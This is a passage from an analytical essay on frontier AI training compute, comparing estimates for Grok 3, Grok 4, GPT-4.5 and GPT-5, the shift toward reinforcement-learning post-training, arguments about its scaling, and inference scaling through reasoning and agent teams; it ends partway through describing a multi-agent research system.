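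Sutskever's view became milder. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. A year earlier he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. He said companies had liked scaling because more compute and data reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. He still expected the data to run out. He agreed that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but didn't believe it would transform everything. He also thought Google might have found a way to get more out of pre-training, which is hard to reconcile with a general plateau.

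### How large the runs were

xAI disclosed more about its training than OpenAI did, though mostly in claims made at product launches. It trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s in Memphis and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025), used ten times as much compute as for Grok-2. That would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2025 Epoch AI had a higher figure, 4.6 × 10^26. Its dataset, *Compute-intensive models*, explains that this came from the training time on the cluster and from xAI's statements that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took around 15 times as much as Grok-2. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate to 3.5 × 10^26.

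At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take 87 days to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 134 days to reach 4.6 × 10^26, so the two figures differ by about a month and a half of training. The comparison with Grok-2 is a weak check on either figure, because Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2 relies partly on xAI's comparison of Grok-2 with Grok 3.

OpenAI published neither the compute nor the number of chips for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's early estimate was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than twice the compute of GPT-4o. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model and charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI started from the hardware instead. Using satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate, it concluded that OpenAI had probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days,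 starting around May 2024. At 40% utilisation, those ranges imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The published estimates all fall within this range. Epoch AI's revised figure of 2.1 × 10^26 is ten times its figure for GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow also assumes a tenfold increase but starts from a slightly higher figure for GPT-4, which gives 2.5 × 10^26. The year-in-review essay *AI in 2025* uses about 4 × 10^26. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several. If some of these were outside Goodyear, Epoch AI's chip count may be too low.

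For Grok 4, released in July 2025, the extra compute went into post-training. xAI says it used a cluster of 200,000 chips to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo writes in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company used ten times as much compute on this stage as it had for Grok 3. A slide at the launch showed the same amount of pre-training for both models.

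Musk said Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", R&D World reported. Taken literally, that would be 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Musk multiplied two tenfold increases, but the one from Grok 3 to Grok 4 applied only to reinforcement learning. Suppose that both models used the same amount of compute for pre-training, and that Grok 4 used as much again for reinforcement learning, ten times as much as Grok 3. Total training compute would then have risen from 1.1 to 2 times the pre-training amount, which is less than double.

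Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It separately estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million, but warns that xAI's statements were often vague. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because 246 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation give only 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take about 57% utilisation, which is above the usual range for large runs, unless xAI did some of the arithmetic at lower precision, where an H100 is faster.

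Reinforcement learning makes high utilisation less likely, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts token by token, which leaves the chips waiting for data from memory. xAI may have meant that the two stages took equal chip time. If so, and if reinforcement learning ran at a fifth to a third of the speed of pre-training, it would have added only 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to a pre-training run of 3 × 10^26. *AI in 2025* puts Grok 4 at roughly 3 × 10^26, below its figure for GPT-4.5. It is therefore uncertain whether Grok 4 was the largest known run, although all three models very probably used more than 10^26 FLOP.

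Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are sometimes grouped with these 2025 models. Meta was still training Behemoth in mid-2025 when Epoch AI estimated its compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the number of parameters and tokens. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites Behemoth as a model with over three times GPT-4's compute that did not clearly outperform its best rivals. But 5.2 × 10^25 is only 2.5 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 and about the same as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, so Behemoth is poor evidence about what a much larger run can achieve. Claude Opus 4 may have used more compute than Behemoth. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, mainly because Opus 4 is larger than Anthropic's Sonnet models.

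### What the extra compute bought

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, which was trained with perhaps a fifth as much compute, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, under a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5. The scores are percentages, and o3-mini ran at its highest reasoning setting.

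| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |

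GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It improved most in factual recall, where larger models have an advantage because they can store more, and in science and mathematics. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. o3-mini, a small model, did much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and fixing software, but GPT-4.5 did better at factual recall and on the freelance coding jobs.

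OpenAI most needed a clear win in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". Epoch AI also suspects that OpenAI originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5.

GPT-4.5 also compared poorly on price. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, and the reasoning model o1 cost $15 and $60. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might not keep offering the model through its API, the service other companies use to build on its models. A month and a half later, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 and offered developers GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8 instead. API support ended on 14 July 2025, according to the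 model-tracking site AI Stats.

People who used GPT-4.5 for conversation were happier with it. According to *AI in 2025*, it was still among the top five models on LMArena nine months after its release. LMArena users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, so the rankings reflect people's preferences more than a model's ability to finish difficult tasks.

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claimed significant improvements in reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the scores shown at the launch put the model ahead of its rivals. But xAI had also given Grok 3 large-scale reinforcement learning, so its scores do not isolate the effect of more pre-training. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet soon rivalled it with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

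There was better evidence that Grok 4 led its rivals. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4 beat Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro on GPQA, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a coding test. It tied with Claude Opus 4 on a test of general knowledge, trailed OpenAI's small o4-mini on scientific coding and came fourth on HumanEval, another coding test.

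xAI's own tests showed a wider margin. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Grok 4 scored 15.9% and Claude Opus 4, the runner-up, 8.6%. xAI also reported 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, which Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* describes as 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. The same article mentions early criticism of the model's coding. *AI in 2025* calls its benchmark results excellent but considers it the most uneven of the leading models. For roughly $490 million of compute, xAI had caught up with the leaders and passed them on several tests, but it had not left them behind.

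### Why the gains looked small

If the returns to pre-training had fallen, GPT-4.5 should have scored below the trend set by earlier models. tmychow tested this with the eight text-only Llama 3 models, of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Because they came out so close together, most of the difference between them should come from compute rather than better methods. tmychow fitted their benchmark scores against pre-training compute, extended the line to GPT-4.5 and found that it scored on or above the line. Allowing for two years of improvement in methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 gave much the same result.

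The test is evidence against a collapse in returns, but it can't rule out a modest decline, because it extends the line to more than six times the compute of the largest Llama model and applies it to a model built with another company's methods. A reader of the post also objected that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, so the finished models' scores may not show how good the pre-trained models were. Some of GPT-4.5's score could therefore come from post-training.

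Even if GPT-4.5 had produced a perfect result, Sutskever could still be right about data, because the web could supply enough text for GPT-4.5 and still be too small for a model ten or a hundred times larger. If he is right, later models will gain little from more pre-training, even with the best post-training and cheap chips to run them, unless developers find or generate much more good data. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Booth that high-quality data was already scarce for reasoning and mathematics. He expected this scarcity to make new methods necessary at each tenfold increase, but not to stop scaling.

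tmychow attributes most of the disappointment to timing. Users had gone almost directly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 they had already received GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. Each took some of the credit for two years of progress. This explains the mood at the launch well, and it fits the employees' unfavourable comparison with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It explains the benchmark table less well. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o was plainly visible, and its worst defeats were against a much smaller model that had learned to reason. If timing was the main problem, larger models will keep improving along the old trend but will seldom look dramatic beside a rival that is three months old. A comparison with models from two years earlier should show the full gain.

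GPT-4.5's losses to o3-mini suggest that it had too little post-training. Until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4.5 still relied mainly on pre-training and did not write out a chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said at the launch that models with more pre-training would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. But it withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API without releasing a reasoning version, and it used its next big round of reinforcement learning to train GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

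Grok 4 is a closer test of this explanation, because xAI kept pre-training about the same as for Grok 3 and increased reinforcement learning tenfold. xAI reported smooth gains throughout the run, and the finished model did best in mathematics and science, where answers are easy to check. This is good evidence that Grok 3 had room to improve without more pre-training, but it does not confirm OpenAI's prediction that large pre-trained models benefit more from reinforcement learning than small ones. tmychow cites some support for that prediction from open-source experiments and from Amodei, who has said that early models had to get larger before they were smart enough for training on human feedback to work.

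If OpenAI's prediction fully explained the results, Grok 4 should have won by more. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result with money because good algorithms are harder to come by. Weaker methods would explain why so much compute produced only a narrow lead. In a fairer test, a developer with strong methods would give the same reinforcement learning to a large and a small model. If too little post-training held back GPT-4.5, the large model should win clearly, even at mathematics and coding.

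*AI in 2025* blames the cost of serving large models more than any fault in scaling. It argues that a model with around 4 trillion parameters was not worth offering to users or turning into a reasoning model in 2025, because the chips of the time had too little memory to run one efficiently. It also estimates that additional compute was about 30 times more efficient when used for post-training than for pre-training. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4.5 fits this account. The company warned about the model's cost on the day of release, charged 15 times GPT-4o's price for output and withdrew it from the API within five months, while LMArena users still rated it highly.

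The cost of serving a large model can explain why OpenAI gave up on GPT-4.5, but not why Grok 3 and Grok 4 failed to clearly outperform their rivals. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for both Grok models, a tenth of GPT-4.5's output price, although each probably took at least as much compute to train. Price is only a rough guide to cost, since xAI may have accepted lower margins to win customers, but xAI could also have kept serving costs down by training a smaller model on more data.

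On this account, very large models will return once chips with more memory make them cheaper to run. tmychow adds an economic reason to expect this. Reasoning models write many tokens for each answer, so a model with three times as many active parameters costs no more per answer if it needs only a third as many tokens. Developers also have to apply reinforcement learning to each new kind of task, and training on one can make a model worse at another, whereas pre-training improves it broadly. As the easier gains from reinforcement learning run out, tmychow expects more pre-training to become the better investment again.

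## GPT-5, a flagship model trained with less compute than its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4 and six months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before it, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have used more than 10^27 FLOP. In September, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI improved its best model while using less compute to train it. Kokotajlo had predicted something close to this for 2024, with companies fine-tuning their existing models instead of building bigger ones.

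### How strong the evidence is

Epoch AI gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5, so the comparison depends on what outsiders can infer about how OpenAI built it. The main clue is the base model, the pre-trained model from which post-training starts. In *TPUv7*, an analysis of Google's AI chips, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. This would mean GPT-5's base model was at least 15 months old when GPT-5 was released, unless OpenAI used GPT-4.5 or a model from a smaller run as the base.

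*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* also says that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model. But its footnote calls this a common guess that nobody has confirmed, and supports it by quoting the sentence from Patel and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

If the guess is right, GPT-5's compute can be roughly estimated from GPT-4o's, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training equal to a tenth of that would bring the total to 4.2 × 10^25, and post-training equal to all of it would bring the total to 7.6 × 10^25. Both totals are below 1.2 × 10^26, the low end of the range estimated from GPT-4.5's probable hardware. To reach Epoch AI's revised figure for GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10^26, OpenAI would have had to use about 4.5 times as much compute on post-training as on pre-training.

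The GPT-4o figure is the weak point because it comes from benchmark scores and could easily be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI probably ranks the two models correctly, but the size of the gap between them is unknown.

OpenAI is much less likely to have secretly done a training run as large as the old pattern implied. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would take 200,000 H100s nearly five months at 40% utilisation. Josh You said it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up that much of the company's hardware, because OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

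### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

OpenAI improved a modest base model mainly through reinforcement learning. This stage needs problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program rewards each attempt with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next step, which is to subtract the average reward for all attempts at the problem from each attempt's reward, then divide the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards.

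Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The cycle repeats with the updated model, often for thousands of steps.

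If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and it uses these up as it improves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results by permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

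Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pre-training, since the model has to generate each token (2 FLOP per active parameter) before training on it (another 6). The model also learns less from each token. In pre-training every token has a known right answer, while in reinforcement learning an attempt of several thousand tokens may receive a single score of 0 or 1.

### Why more post-training paid better than more pre-training

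Before reasoning models, post-training compute stayed at about 1% of pre-training compute, partly because post-training relied heavily on example answers and preferences from people. This limited how much compute a developer could usefully use. Problems with checkable answers loosened that limit, because a model can attempt them as many times as the developer's chips allow.

The first reasoning models still used little compute for reinforcement learning. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (You, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that this stage took less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, in the case of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. For DeepSeek-R1, it cites an earlier estimate by Erdil of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pre-training compute, costing around $1 million.

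The DeepSeek figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP is probably too high. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's paper, report that a related model, R1-Zero, used 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilisation those hours come to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. R1 had some further training, but it would have needed several times as much as R1-Zero to reach 6 × 10^23.

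Post-training started from such a low level that it could grow severalfold with little extra compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on post-training. Tripling pre-training raises the total from 101 to 301, while tripling post-training raises it to only 103. Epoch AI judged that with the new methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training, so the developer could get the same improvement with a hundredth of the extra compute. In a January 2025 essay that You quotes, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on post-training was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and billions.

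Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model like GPT-4.5. Under the old approach, OpenAI might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a $20 million base model to the same overall performance, so the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

These figures are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost around $500 million. GPT-5's post-training probably cost far more than $2 million, since Epoch AI believes OpenAI scaled this stage as far as it could.

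The tenfold reduction in pre-training is also very rough. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, estimates how much more pre-training an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute used to pre-train the ordinary model. On the science test GPQA, OpenAI's o1 performed like a GPT-4o with about nine times the pre-training. A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a central figure of 10, but the estimates ranged from 1 to 100.

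Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. Their estimate could also be too low because they ignored other improvements in methods. In the Claude comparison, only about half of the gain came from training, and the rest came from longer answers, which raise the cost of inference. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were weakest on tasks such as creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken. The tenfold figure is therefore most useful for mathematics, science and coding.

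### Why OpenAI did not post-train a larger model

OpenAI had already pre-trained GPT-4.5 and could have applied these post-training methods to it, but Epoch AI says they were too new to use on a model that large without a lot of testing. Researchers had to find out which problems, rewards and settings worked. Each trial requires the model to generate many attempts, which takes more time and compute on a larger model.

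GPT-4.5's output price was 15 times GPT-4o's. If the cost of generating text differed by a similar factor, a budget for fifteen trials on a GPT-4o-sized model would pay for one on GPT-4.5. The cost of a single trial is very uncertain. One guess discussed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was that the compute for training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, but a commenter thought this was 10 to 100 times too low.

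Training environments were another constraint. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, where a model can act and a program can check the result. SemiAnalysis reports that copied websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser. Even 500 would cost only $10 million, and OpenAI could reuse them for later models, so their price alone was not the constraint. But developers needed a far wider range of tasks, and designing them takes time. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) says Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year.

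OpenAI had little time to spare because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Pre-training another large model and then post-training it would have delayed the release further. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as its data, experiments and schedule allowed.

A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. However, distillation would have lowered serving costs without saving development time, because OpenAI would have had to train the large model first.

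This account explains OpenAI's choice without assuming that pre-training had stopped working, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. A company that had lost faith in larger base models would also have put its effort into post-training, and GPT-5 would look much the same to outsiders.

### Why the saving was temporary

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. With pre-training held at 100 units and post-training starting at 1, the budget would change as follows:

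| Months | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Increase in total over four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute adds almost nothing to the total. After eight months, post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, and the next tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. From then on, a developer can scale post-training only as fast as its total training compute, which Josh You estimates can grow about 4× a year.

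The starting point and growth rate are uncertain. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which came out four months earlier, and You takes this to mean compute for reinforcement learning. If o1's post-training compute was 1% of its pre-training compute and the pace continued, post-training would have matched pre-training just as OpenAI released GPT-5. xAI's launch slide suggests that Grok 4 had reached that point in July. A slower pace or a lower start would only have delayed the match. If post-training compute started at 1% and grew tenfold every eight months instead of four, it would still match pre-training in 16 months.

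### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

The table shows how much compute additional reinforcement learning requires. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that developers also gain little from it once it requires substantial compute.

Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show how the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rises with compute. Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. The second slope is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold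 over the training of o1 and o3 together.

He then compared this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times the inference compute to match the gain from 100 times the training compute. For the same gain, reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute, so an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

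Ord estimates that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training, which was possible only because they started with so little. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He therefore expected cheap scaling to end after one or two more tenfold increases beyond GPT-5. In his original essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published a month earlier, he had allowed for only one.

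Ord's figure of a million is uncertain because it combines several rough ratios. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference for the same gain, instead of twice as many, a GPT-sized improvement would take about 30,000 times the compute. No developer could afford that either, so Ord's conclusion would hold even if his estimate were off by that much. His evidence from GPT-5 is weaker because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning it used. He notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which would fit a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

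Capabilities progress did not slow down as developers turned to this kind of training. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before. This is poor evidence against Ord, who accepts that the early gains were large and took little compute. The index also mixes the effects of reinforcement learning, longer answers and other improvements, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

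A better objection is that Ord's slopes reflect the methods OpenAI used on a few models in 2024 and 2025. Developers have a strong incentive to find methods that let models learn more from each attempt, and they can apply reinforcement learning to a better base model. Several experiments have tested how much these changes matter.

### What experiments have measured

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta or American universities, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves language models. They trained mainly on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

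pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the team's best method, B was about 2. With that value, the model makes 80% of its possible gain by twice C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, so on a fixed set of problems, more compute eventually raises the pass rate by almost nothing.

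When the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000 hours, the prediction closely matched the actual results. A developer can therefore compare methods in short trials before paying for a long run. Such comparisons had been much harder for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Early results alone are not enough to choose a method, because some methods that led at first had lower ceilings.

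Small technical choices could raise the ceiling a lot. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas repeated runs of the same method differed by only about 0.02. Allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling.

The base model mattered too. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. This supports OpenAI's claim at the launch of GPT-4.5 that better pre-trained models are a stronger foundation for reasoning, although the two models also had different architectures. It also weakens Ord's case against further scaling, because a developer that improves its base model can get better performance from the same amount of reinforcement learning compute.

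Cheng and colleagues studied how a developer should divide a fixed training budget among the number of problems in each step, the attempts per problem and the number of steps, which multiply to give the total number of attempts. In about 120,000 hours of experiments on Nvidia H200 chips, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. More attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems, which it could already solve, and helped it find rare correct solutions to hard ones. In one set of experiments, raising the attempts per problem from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no further improvement. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a limit is to be expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed, much as a larger model needs more data in pre-training.

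*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found similar predictability outside language models, in two video-game environments where small experiments predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. In one of the games, however, the best model size did not always rise with compute.

All these experiments are tiny by leading developers' standards. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took about a thousandth of the chip time that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, even allowing for newer chips. The experiments also tested models mainly on problems like those used in training, so the curves provide little evidence about how well the skills carry over to other work. Still, they suggest that Ord was right about diminishing returns on a given model and set of tasks, but that extending his slopes to better methods and larger base models would be too pessimistic.

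### The prediction for GPT-6

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was using more and more compute. Once both stages needed a lot of it, OpenAI would have less reason not to scale up pre-training. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips, including those at its new data centre in Abilene, Texas. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly wrote in a post that Transformer quotes that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

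The prediction doesn't depend on Epoch AI's optimism about post-training. On Ord's ratios, tripling the compute for reinforcement learning helps only as much as increasing pre-training compute by about 44%. That was still an efficient use of compute when reinforcement learning made up 1% of training compute, because tripling it added only 2% to the total. If the gains from each stage grow with the logarithm of its compute and add up, and tripling either stage is equally useful, a developer should favour post-training until the two stages use equal compute. On Ord's ratios, the developer should do so only until post-training uses a third as much compute as pre-training. Beyond that point, which comes sooner on Ord's ratios, the best plan is to enlarge both stages together. The argument fails only if more pre-training no longer helps. Ord wrote that pre-training scaling had stalled, so his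 main disagreement with Epoch AI is about whether more pre-training still helps.

Epoch AI cautioned that developers might run short of good pre-training data or training environments, in which case more chips would not be enough. It also thought that a return to the old growth rate might not last long. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. If OpenAI used a very large model to generate training data for GPT-6, GPT-6's training compute might exceed GPT-4.5's only if the larger model's training were counted.

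The prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 was also fairly modest. GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which GPT-6 could exceed with less than half the compute of Grok 4. OpenAI tested the prediction with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the scale once expected of GPT-5, was not expected until 2027.

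## Reasoning models and agent teams

Reinforcement learning also led OpenAI's reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a user can get a better answer by paying for more inference. Developers then had several copies of a model work on one task, much like the bureaucracies of many model calls that Kokotajlo forecast in 2021. Researchers call both approaches inference scaling, because both get better results from a finished model by running it for longer. Kokotajlo expected developers to do this while training runs stopped growing, so it matters whether they built the new systems instead of doing larger runs or in addition to them.

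### Three ways to spend more compute on one answer

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is a longer chain of reasoning. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer uses roughly 100 times as much compute as one that answers immediately. The extra tokens let the model work in steps, detect a mistake and try another approach. But each step builds on the ones before it, so the user has to wait, and an early error can spoil the rest.

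A developer can also run the model many times in parallel and select one result. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being right, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one right answer. The system still has to identify a right answer, which is easy for code that must pass a set of tests. For other questions, it can use a model to judge the answers or take the most common one, which fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

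A team of agents divides up a task. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, taking an action such as a web search, reading the result and choosing the next action. One agent may plan while others carry out parts of the plan or check the results. Each agent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so a team can read far more than a single agent. But agents learn about each other's work only through messages, which leave out some of it.

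### What longer reasoning did for o1 and o3

OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy in mathematics rising steadily with inference compute, and o3, announced in December 2024, continued the trend. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 post, o3 scored 88% on the science test GPQA, where 70% is PhD level. It also solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours to solve, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces would have placed it 175th in the world. OpenAI has since reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model.

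According to the post, OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in the o-series to longer chains of thought. But o3 also received about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and that training makes long chains useful. The two causes are therefore hard to separate, and o3 is poor evidence that inference can substitute for training.

Based on work by Epoch AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that using ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as using three to ten times the pre-training compute. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

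Even if longer answers can replace a lot of training compute, they require extra compute every time someone uses the model. By the 6 FLOP and 2 FLOP rules, training Llama 3.1 405B took as much compute as processing 47 trillion tokens with the finished model. If users generated 10 trillion tokens a year, making answers ten times as long would add 90 trillion, or nearly two training runs' worth of compute each year. Longer reasoning therefore adds little compute when it is used for a few difficult questions, but a lot when it is used to improve every answer for a mass market.

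### An orchestrator with sub-agents

The research feature in Anthropic's assistant, Claude, is close to what Kokotajlo described. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants the names of all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The system handles such a request as follows:

1. A lead agent, the orchestrator, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, which holds only 200,000 tokens.
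2. It creates sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and a clear limit to its task. Here each could take some of the companies.
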